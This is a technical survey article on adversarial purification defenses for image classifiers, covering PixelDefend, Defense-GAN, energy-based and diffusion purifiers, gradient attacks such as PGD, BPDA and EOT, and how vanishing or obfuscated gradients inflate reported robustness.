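# Vanishing gradients and false robustness in generative and diffusion-based input purification

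## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and the idea of cleaning the input

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often make such a network misclassify a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Before a picture reaches the classifier, a second program, the purifier, alters it to try to remove whatever an attacker added. The purifier uses a generative model, a network trained on ordinary images to reproduce what they look like. Researchers have built purifiers on several kinds of generative model since 2017, more recently on diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step.

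Published results have often overstated how robust these defenses are. Researchers usually test a defense by attacking it, and most strong attacks rely on a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. Because a purifier is a long computation, gradients through it can come out as zero or noise, or need more memory than a graphics card has. The attack then fails, and the reported results look the same as they would if the defense were robust.

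### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would move each image into another class. They succeeded with every sample on every network they studied. These changes reduce accuracy far more than random noise of the same size. A network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under so much random noise that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified many of the adversarial examples.

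The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the model give the wrong output. For an image x with true label y, the input x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier f gives it a label other than y and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

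The size of δ is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), so the attacker can change a few values by a lot or many values by a little. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defenses, set the standard that most papers now follow. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, the budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

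The fractions arise because computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows every red, green and blue value to change by up to eight levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about 2.3 levels in each if spread evenly, or 127 levels if only one value changes.

These limits are small enough that the true label should stay the same. They are also artificial, since a real attacker has no reason to stay within a norm bound. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this threat model is highly limited and defend it only on the ground that a system that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. A system that passes the test could still fail against those attacks, so passing is much weaker evidence than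 failing.

An evaluation must state what the attacker knows, as well as the budget that limits what the attacker may do. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the classifier and the defense. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only the keys secret. If a defense draws fresh random numbers for each input, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values.

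### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attack is a search for the permitted δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The loss L is the quantity that training drives down, and it is high when the classifier gives little probability to the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard search. Starting from x, or from a random point near it, the attacker repeats

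xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) ]

The term ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Taking the sign discards the magnitudes, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 100 moves two levels at a time and stays between 92 and 108, however many steps the attacker takes. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

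Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as arguably the most widely used and most powerful attack of its type. But the original experiments used plain networks and networks that had undergone adversarial training, or training on the adversarial examples that PGD finds. None of these networks had a purifier in front, and the conjecture applies to networks that do only if the gradient through the purifier is still informative.

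PGD can fail even against an ordinary network. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced some failures to a fixed step size and others to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1, numerical rounding turns the gradient of that loss into zero. This happened to almost every entry of the gradient on one CIFAR-10 model. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing any of the model's decisions.

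Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases they measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported. AutoAttack became the usual test for adversarially trained networks, but it suits diffusion purifiers less well. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such defenses.

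If a system randomly transforms its input before classifying it, a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over several draws before each step of the attack. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients: ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))], where t is the random transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised the method for physical objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treating changes in camera angle and lighting as the random transformation. They printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made a classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

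### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Evaluators therefore estimate it by running an attack and counting the images that the classifier still labels correctly.

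Suppose an attack on 1,000 test images fools the classifier on 400 of them. Anyone can verify these failures by feeding in the altered images and checking the labels. For each of the other 600, the attack found no harmful perturbation. One may not exist, or the attacker may have chosen a poor step size, stopped too early or followed a bad gradient. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and a better attack could lower this bound.

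One working attack is therefore enough to refute a claim of robustness, whereas a defender would have to show that no attack works. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable mistake in how they are applied. For example, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) changed how the attack on a leading diffusion purifier computed its gradient, which lowered the purifier's measured robust accuracy by more than 27 percentage points. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation of a given size can change a label, but this bound is often well below the accuracy measured under attack.

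### Putting a purifier in front of the classifier

A purification defense replaces the classifier f(x) with f(g(x)), where g is the purifier. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) gave this family of defenses its name. It was based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie mostly in regions where the training distribution has low probability, so the classifier was trained on few examples there. If so, moving an input slightly back towards probable images should restore the right label and leave clean images nearly unchanged.

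An operator can add a purifier to a classifier already in service without changing the classifier. Adversarial training, by contrast, requires retraining the network, takes more computation than ordinary training, and protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the diffusion purifier DiffPure, cites a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The network kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, 19.2% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and 4.8% under an attack that slightly warped the image instead of changing its colours. A purifier is trained only on clean images, without an attack or a classifier, so its training is not specific to one norm.

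The claim that purification makes no assumption about the attack needs qualifying, because someone must choose how strongly to purify, and the right strength depends on the size of the disturbance. Song and colleagues let their purifier change pixels by somewhat more than they expected an attacker to. In DiffPure, the main setting is how much noise the purifier adds before removing it, and the best amount for attacks that bend the image was twice that for ℓ∞ attacks. Purification also moves computation from training to use, since every input, attacked or not, must pass through the generative model.

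The standard benchmark RobustBench also excludes most purifiers. Its rules bar systems that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization loop on each input, on the ground that such features often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. Most purifiers have at least one of these features. Croce and colleagues left room to admit such defenses once a reliable standard test exists for them.

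### Masked and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model gives an attacker no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. It can arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some classifiers trained on voting data had gradients of exactly zero during attacks because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Gradient masking is a constant risk in purifiers. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient of one compression-based purifier with random noise and got comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient had been little help to the attack.

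In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied gradient masking that results from the way a defense works. They called this obfuscated gradients and distinguished three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defense contains a step without a usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. One defense that Athalye and colleagues studied turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves that row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. With pixel changes of up to 0.031 (roughly 8/255), the designers' own attack reduced accuracy to 50%, and the attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0%.

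Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, so a gradient from a single run is a poor estimate. One defense resized and padded each image at random. Its designers considered an attack over many random choices computationally impossible, and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random choices, reduced the accuracy to zero.

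Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense evaluates a network many times, feeding each output into the next evaluation. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, multiplies the derivatives of all these steps, and the product can shrink towards zero or grow too large to use. Purifiers that sample or optimize in a loop are defenses of this kind, and many also use randomness.

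For gradients that are missing or unusable, the study introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards, and swaps in a simpler, differentiable function only when computing the gradient. A purifier is supposed to return an image close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives the rule

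∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and uses that gradient to update the unpurified image. Each update is slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must use the real purifier. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

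Using the identity in place of a purifier's derivative, as BPDA does here, can be inaccurate even when the purifier barely changes its input, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. A fine staircase, for example, stays close to a straight ramp, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. In that case the substitution helps the attacker, since the ramp's slope gives a useful direction and the staircase's does not. But if a purifier pushes images in particular directions, the identity omits that effect, so a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness.

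Athalye and colleagues applied these tools to nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of them completely and one partly. Two of the seven, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, were purifiers. The attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% but only partly circumvented Defense-GAN. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the attacks could not reduce their robustness below the claimed levels.

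The count covers one conference in one year, but the pattern continued in later defenses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents attacks built individually for thirteen of them. According to Croce and colleagues, several defenses of that period had already been tested against attacks adapted to their design, and many still broke under new ones.

Evaluation practice is still uneven in 2026. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents read, computes exact gradients through every denoising step of the diffusion defenses it attacks and uses BPDA only for image compression. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) still lists memory limits and unstable random gradients as obstacles to testing purifiers properly. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification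 with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which applies purification to faked speech, attacks its own defense with BPDA and EOT because differentiating through the denoising process takes too much computation.

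## How generative models are used to project an input

The argument for purification has three premises:

1. Adversarial images lie where the distribution of ordinary images has low probability.
2. A purifier can move an adversarial image to where the probability is high without changing what the image shows.
3. The classifier labels images in high-probability regions correctly.

Researchers often call purification a projection. In geometry, projecting a point onto a set means finding the nearest point in that set. Here, the set would be all realistic images. If the three premises held for every image an attacker might submit, the defended classifier would be robust. But the evidence for them comes mostly from averages over many images, and an attacker looks for exceptions.

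### Evidence for the premises

Song and colleagues used a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of an image one colour value at a time, to test whether adversarial images are improbable. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, then measured the likelihood of test images before and after adding random noise or applying one of four attacks on a classifier. The noise and the attacks each changed a colour value by at most eight levels. In their histograms, the altered images had clearly lower likelihoods than the clean ones.

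The histograms use bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability, divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower figure means a more probable image, and CIFAR-10 test images average 3.0. Since each image has 3,072 values, an increase of 0.01 makes an image nearly two billion times less probable.

To turn likelihoods into a statistical test, Song and colleagues ranked each new image among the N training images. If T training images are no more probable than the new one, its p-value is

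p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

If a new image is at least as probable as only 499 of 50,000 training images, its p-value is 0.01. Images from the training distribution should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and clean test images nearly did. The p-values of images altered by random noise, FGSM or an early form of PGD were far from evenly spread. Two attacks that search for the smallest effective change produced a smaller but still significant deviation.

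Low probability alone does not cause misclassification. Of 10,000 test images with random noise, 9,874 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the clean ones. Yet the classifier still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones.

Song and colleagues replied that tolerance of noise comes from the network's design, not from the data. They described a modified classifier that gives a random label to any image above 4.5 bits per dimension. They calculated that it would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on noisy ones. The example shows that a classifier can do well on test images and still fail on improbable ones, but it does not explain why real classifiers fail on adversarial images and not on noisy images that are also improbable.

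Other generative models separated adversarial from clean images less sharply. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) used a model that gives improbable images a high "energy", and found the energy of adversarial images only marginally higher than that of clean images. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) measured how far an image lies from the nearest one that its model can generate. This distance exposed large adversarial changes to handwritten digits, but could not detect small ones without many false alarms.

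The attacks in the PixelCNN and Defense-GAN detection tests targeted only the classifier. The results show that such attacks tend to produce images that the generative model assigns low probability. They don't show whether an attacker could deliberately search for and find adversarial images that the generative model assigns high probability. Song and colleagues noted that a PixelCNN easily reveals changes that lower an image's probability, but not changes that raise it.

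Researchers usually test whether a classifier can handle purified images by measuring its accuracy on clean images that have passed through the purifier. On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered this accuracy from 92% to 85%, and the energy-based purifier lowered it from 95% to 84%. Accuracy with DiffPure was 89% at its main setting. These averages cover only unattacked images, and a generative model can itself produce images that the classifier mislabels.

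### PixelDefend: one colour value at a time

PixelDefend looks for the image x* with the highest probability p(x*) among those whose colour values each differ from the input's by at most ε_defend. Song and colleagues set ε_defend to 16 levels on CIFAR-10. This leaves up to 33 options for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, far too many combinations to search exhaustively.

PixelDefend goes through the image row by row, column by column and colour by colour. At each position, the PixelCNN gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values, based on the values already chosen. PixelDefend then picks the most probable value within the permitted range. An input value of 100, for example, can become anything from 84 to 116.

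This search is greedy: it never revisits a choice. The most probable value at one position may make all the later ones less probable, so the search may miss the most probable image in the permitted range. Song and colleagues compared it with a standard gradient-based optimizer on ten attacked images, starting the optimizer from 100 random points for each. Most of the optimizer's runs ended at images even less probable than the attacked ones. The greedy search did much better, but its purified images were still less probable than clean ones.

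Purification also moved the p-values closer to a uniform distribution. For the two attacks that make the smallest changes, the likelihood test could barely distinguish purified images from clean ones. This supports the claim that PixelDefend raises an image's probability under the generative model, at least for attacks designed without knowledge of the defense.

The permitted range also limits the damage the purifier can do. With a very large ε_defend, PixelDefend would turn every input into the same most probable image, and the classifier would mislabel most of them. Song and colleagues tried an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if it is already probable enough. They chose the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, and acknowledged that this version was no longer independent of the attack.

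### Defense-GAN: searching for a generated image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z, called a latent code, into an image, while the other network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Defense-GAN uses the trained generator to replace the input. It searches for the code z that minimises

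‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. The classifier therefore sees only images that the generator can produce.

The search starts from R random codes and improves each with L steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes z in the direction that reduces the error. Samangouei and colleagues used 10 starts and 200 steps in their main experiments. They based the method on a theoretical result that, for GANs with enough capacity and successful training, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one approaches zero. That result concerns clean images, and they only hypothesized that the search would remove adversarial noise.

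Of the purifiers described here, Defense-GAN comes closest to projection in the geometric sense. However, gradient descent often stops at a code that is only better than nearby codes, so the number of starts matters a great deal. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy on clean images was 70.4% with one start and 99.7% with twenty, at 100 steps per start.

More steps improved accuracy on attacked digits only up to a point. Samangouei and colleagues attacked the digits with FGSM, using gradients from a substitute network, and allowed changes of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 starts, accuracy rose from 79.6% at 25 steps to 93.3% at 400. It then fell to 90.8% at 1,600, even though the longer search approximates the nearest generated image more closely. They attribute the drop to the long search also reproducing some of the adversarial noise. Accuracy on clean digits kept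 rising throughout.

### Energy-based purification: a long random walk

An energy-based model is a network U that gives each image a single number, its energy, and defines the image's probability as

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. No one can compute it for images of realistic size, but the gradient of log p(x) is −∇U(x), which doesn't depend on Z. A purifier can therefore move an image towards higher probability without computing Z.

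Hill and colleagues did this with Langevin dynamics, a procedure that combines steps towards lower energy with random noise. Starting from the input x₀, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τ nₖ

where nₖ is fresh Gaussian noise and τ = 0.01 sets the step size. They ran 1,500 steps. Without the energy term, the noise alone would by then shift each colour value by about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 99 of the 255 levels. The energy term has to keep rebuilding a realistic image throughout the run.

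In theory, running a Langevin chain for enough steps removes the attack because the output becomes a random draw from the model's distribution, independent of the input. Hill and colleagues pointed out that this property is "too extreme", because the image's class would also be lost. Their defense relies on the period before that happens, when the chain moves among images of the same kind. They did not prove that the attack disappears before the class does.

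In Hill and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Many energy-based models cannot support such long runs, because their images become unrealistically saturated. Hill and colleagues avoided this by changing the optimization method partway through training. They also averaged the classifier's outputs over 150 separate runs for each image, since a single run could give the wrong label by chance.

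### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. Time t runs from 0, the original image, to 1, almost pure noise. DiffPure follows this process only as far as a chosen time t* and then returns to 0. The outward step has a closed formula:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · n

Here x is the input, attacked or not, and n is Gaussian noise. The factor α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 towards 0, at a rate set by the noise schedule β. Under the usual linear schedule, t* = 0.1 multiplies the pixel values by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since diffusion models usually scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, this standard deviation is about 41 of the 255 levels, or about five times the usual attack budget of eight levels.

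DiffPure then solves the reverse equation in small steps of length Δt:

x ← x + ½β(t) · [x + 2s(x, t)] · Δt + √(β(t)Δt) · n

The network s estimates the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable at noise level t. The term in x undoes the earlier shrinking, and n is new noise drawn at every step. With Δt = 0.001, going from t* = 0.1 back to 0 takes 100 steps. Nie and colleagues found that making the steps ten times smaller hardly changed the measured robustness.

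The noise is essential to purification. A diffusion model can also run in both directions without randomness, by solving an ordinary differential equation, but Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) pointed out in *Purify++* that this round trip restores the input exactly, including anything an attacker has added.

Accurate sampling seems to matter less for purification than for generating images from scratch. When Zhang, Luo and Zhang cut the number of steps from 100 to 25 with a simple solver, the quality of images generated from scratch dropped sharply, but accuracy on attacked images fell only from 89.3% to 88.0%. They suggested that purification tolerates coarse steps because it starts from a slightly noisy picture rather than pure noise.

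### Two theorems and the choice of t*

Nie and colleagues supported DiffPure with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 compares pₜ, the distribution of clean images after noising to time t, with qₜ, the distribution of adversarial images after the same noising. It measures their difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. Its rate of change is

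∂D_KL(pₜ‖qₜ)/∂t = −½β(t) · D_F(pₜ‖qₜ) ≤ 0

The term D_F is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions, so it cannot be negative. The divergence therefore keeps falling as noise increases, unless the distributions are already the same. The proof assumes that both distributions are smooth and fall off quickly at extreme pixel values. Nie and colleagues concluded that enough noise would make adversarial changes negligible.

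Theorem 3.2 concerns the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x₀. It assumes that the score never exceeds a fixed size, ½Cₛ. Then, with a chosen probability,

‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C + γ(t*) · Cₛ

where δ is the attacker's change and γ(t*) is half the integral of β up to t*. The constant C depends on the number of colour values and on the chosen probability. The last two terms grow with t*, which Nie and colleagues took as a reason to keep the noise low: too much would destroy the features that identify the class.

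Neither theorem gives a value for t*, so the authors found one by experiment. As they increased t*, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, they used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks and 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks. They chose 0.15 for ImageNet, and 0.4 or 0.5 for high-resolution faces, on which they allowed larger attacks. If the attacks in such a search are too weak, the chosen t* may be wrong.

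### GDMP: repeated runs and guidance

The guided diffusion model for purification (GDMP) is designed to remove more of the attack while preserving more of the image. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced one long run with several short ones. On CIFAR-10, it used either four runs of 36 noising and 36 denoising steps or two runs of 50 each, with a diffusion model whose full process takes 1,000 steps. A 36-step run adds noise of only about 16 pixel levels. An adversarial change that survives one run may disappear in the next, but too many runs make the image drift from the original.

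To limit this drift, GDMP adds a guidance term that pulls the image back towards the input. An ordinary denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ, both supplied by the diffusion model. GDMP changes the mean to

μ − s · Σ · ∇D(xₜ, x_adv,t)

where xₜ is the image under purification and x_adv,t is the attacked input with noise added to the same level. D measures the distance between them, either as mean squared error or as a loss of structural similarity. The number s sets the strength of the pull. Since the attacked input differs only slightly from the clean image, staying close to it should preserve the content.

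The same pull can also restore the attack. Wang and colleagues therefore made it strong while noise hides most of the adversarial change and weak towards the end:

sₜ = a · 3√(1 − ᾱₜ) / (ε√ᾱₜ)

Here ᾱₜ corresponds to α(t) in DiffPure, ε is the attacker's budget, and a is a constant chosen by experiment. Because the formula contains ε, the defender has to assume an attack size in advance.

Guidance raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.7% to 90.1% against an attacker who did not know about the purifier. But when Lee and Kim used a stronger attack on GDMP, with gradients computed through a shortened copy of the purifier, the version without guidance was the most robust. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore leaves guidance out when it evaluates GDMP.

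### What the argument leaves unproved

None of these methods computes an exact projection. PixelDefend's greedy search can miss the most probable image, and Defense-GAN's descent can stop at a poor match. The Langevin and diffusion purifiers draw a random image rather than searching for the nearest realistic one. A more exact projection would not necessarily help, since a longer search made Defense-GAN weaker and a complete Langevin run would erase the image's class. Each method depends on stopping at the right point, which its designers found by testing against particular attacks.

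DiffPure's theorems do not fill this gap. Theorem 3.2 only bounds the distance between the purified and clean images, and it does not involve labels. The bound includes the attacker's change in full and is lowest at t* = 0, when no purification takes place. It is also so loose that it would hold even if purification moved the image much further from the original than the attack had. For CIFAR-10 with t* = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the bound's middle term alone is about 27, whereas an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 3.5 on the same scale.

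Theorem 3.1 applies to any two distributions that meet its smoothness conditions, so it covers clean pictures of cats and clean pictures of dogs as well as clean and attacked pictures. Adding noise brings the two distributions in each pair closer together. Purification works only if the attack vanishes before the difference between cats and dogs does, and the theorem does not compare how fast each one vanishes.

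The divergence is also an average over a whole population of images, so a small value does not guarantee that the purified classifier gets any particular image right. An attacker who knows the purifier will look for the images that the classifier gets wrong.

At t* = 0.1, noise of 41 levels easily hides a change of eight levels in any single colour value. But the attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image together. Measured along the direction of that combined change, the attack is about 0.95 × 3.5 / 0.32 ≈ 10 times the standard deviation of the noise. The noisy image therefore still contains the attack. Whether the attack reaches the classifier depends on how the denoising network responds to it, which neither theorem describes.

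## Vanishing and exploding gradients in a long sampling chain

How much of an attack gets through a purifier depends on how the purifier's output responds to small changes in its input. For a purifier that works in many steps, this response is a product with one factor per step, so it can vanish or explode. Designers of purifiers have often cited this effect to explain why gradient attacks on their defenses failed. The effect is real, but it depends on more than the number of steps, and attackers can often get around it.

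### The gradient as a product of Jacobians

Suppose a purifier has K steps. It starts from the input x₀ = x, step k computes xₖ = hₖ(xₖ₋₁), and the classifier receives x_K. The Jacobian Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of step k's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image it has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. The gradient that PGD needs is

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Kᵀ v

where v is the classifier's own gradient at the purified image. Backpropagation starts with v and works from the last step back to the first. BPDA with the identity function replaces the whole product of Jacobians by 1 and uses v directly.

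A Jacobian stretches some directions and compresses others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. If every singular value in a 100-step chain is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ of its original length. If every one is 1.1, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800. In a 1,500-step chain, factors much closer to 1 have a similar effect, since 0.99¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.01¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 3 million.

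Real chains are less uniform, since one step may stretch a direction that the previous step compressed. Steps that barely change the image have Jacobians close to the identity matrix, so dividing the same overall change into more steps has little effect on the gradient's final size. A hundred steps that each scale the gradient by 0.99 shrink it to 0.366 of its original size, and a thousand steps that each scale it by 0.999 shrink it to 0.368.

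### Langevin steps

In the energy-based purifier of Hill and colleagues, the Jacobian of one Langevin step is

J = I − (τ²/2) ∇²U(xₖ)

The noise does not appear in the step's derivative because it does not depend on the image. The Hessian ∇²U, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the energy curves around the current image. In a direction with curvature λ, the step multiplies a small change by 1 − τ²λ/2.

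The signal shrinks where the energy curves upwards, as in a valley, and λ is positive, and it grows on a ridge, where λ is negative. It also grows in valleys so sharply curved that λ exceeds 4/τ², because each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the original distance. With τ = 0.01, that limit is 40,000. Over 1,500 steps with the same τ, a constant curvature of 100 would shrink a signal to about 0.0005 of its size, and one of −100 would enlarge it about 1,800 times.

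To find which effect dominates in their purifier, Hill and colleagues calculated its maximal Lyapunov exponent. This is the long-run average exponential rate at which a tiny difference between two paths grows when both receive the same noise. A positive exponent means that the difference grows exponentially, which is the definition of chaos. When they varied the noise strength, the exponent rose from zero to positive values just below the strength used in the defense. The product of Jacobians in this purifier therefore tends to explode in at least one direction.

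They argued that this chaos is a defense because an attacker cannot get informative gradients through it, even with BPDA. Their results support this only in part. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the purifier kept 78.9% accuracy against an attack on the classifier alone. BPDA, with gradients averaged over 15 runs, lowered accuracy to 54.9%.

In a chaotic chain, a tiny change to the input greatly changes the output when the noise sequence is fixed, but the output averaged over many noise sequences may hardly depend on the input. The gradient of a single run is then huge, while the gradient of the average is small. An attacker needs the gradient of the average but has to estimate it from single runs, and may need a great many runs before the large, conflicting gradients cancel out.

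Even short chains can give poor gradients. Two earlier energy-based defenses, IGEBM and JEM, used only about ten Langevin steps, and their designers attacked them with gradients through every step. Hill and colleagues found that a simpler attack using only the classifier's gradient was as strong or much stronger. An attack with the full gradient should do at least as well as one that ignores the purifier. Hill and colleagues suspected that the second derivatives needed to differentiate a Langevin step had made the gradients less useful.

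### Descent steps in Defense-GAN

One step of Defense-GAN's search for a latent code z, with step size η, is

z ← z − η ∇_z ‖G(z) − x‖²

The Jacobian of the new code with respect to the old one is A = I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of the reconstruction error:

H = 2 [ J_Gᵀ J_G + Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z) − xᵢ) ∇²Gᵢ(z) ]

J_G is the generator's Jacobian, and the sum runs over the colour values in the image. The term J_Gᵀ J_G cannot produce negative curvature, but the sum can, especially while the match is still poor. A step shrinks a signal in a direction with curvature μ if μ is between 0 and 2/η. It enlarges the signal if μ is negative, as on a ridge between two good matches, or if μ exceeds 2/η.

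Unlike the Langevin chain, this search does not start from the input image. The starting code is random, and x enters afresh at every step through the reconstruction error. The derivative of the final code z_L is therefore a sum with one contribution from each step:

∂z_L/∂x = B_L + A_L B_{L−1} + A_L A_{L−1} B_{L−2} + …

Here each B = 2ηJ_Gᵀ is the direct effect of x on one step. If the matrices A shrink signals, the contributions of the early steps disappear but those of the last steps remain.

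A one-dimensional generator G(z) = wz shows the difference. After L steps, the derivative of the generated value with respect to the input is 1 − aᴸ, where a = 1 − 2ηw² is the factor for one step. With a = 0.9 and the 200 steps that Defense-GAN uses, the derivative is within one part in a billion of 1. In a chain that starts from the image, the same factor would shrink the gradient to almost zero. Growth is the greater danger in Defense-GAN, because a factor of 1.1 would enlarge the contribution of the earliest step about 190 million times.

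Defense-GAN searches from several random starts and keeps the best match. A small change to the input can change which start gives that match, so the output jumps and has no derivative at that point.

Samangouei and colleagues expected the search loop to make gradient attacks difficult, and their tests seemed to confirm it. They unrolled the loop and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to find small successful changes, with no limit on the size of the change. The attack caused errors on 30% of images for the most vulnerable classifier and under 5% for the strongest. An attacker with no limit could replace a 3 with a 7, so a working attack should succeed every time. Athalye and colleagues inferred that unrolling had broken the gradients. Their BPDA attack, which avoided differentiating through the loop, reduced accuracy to 55% with small changes.

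### Five different failures

Such failures can occur because the gradient is tiny, huge, undefined, noisy or impractical to compute. Researchers often attribute them all to "vanishing gradients", but these problems have different causes and need different remedies.

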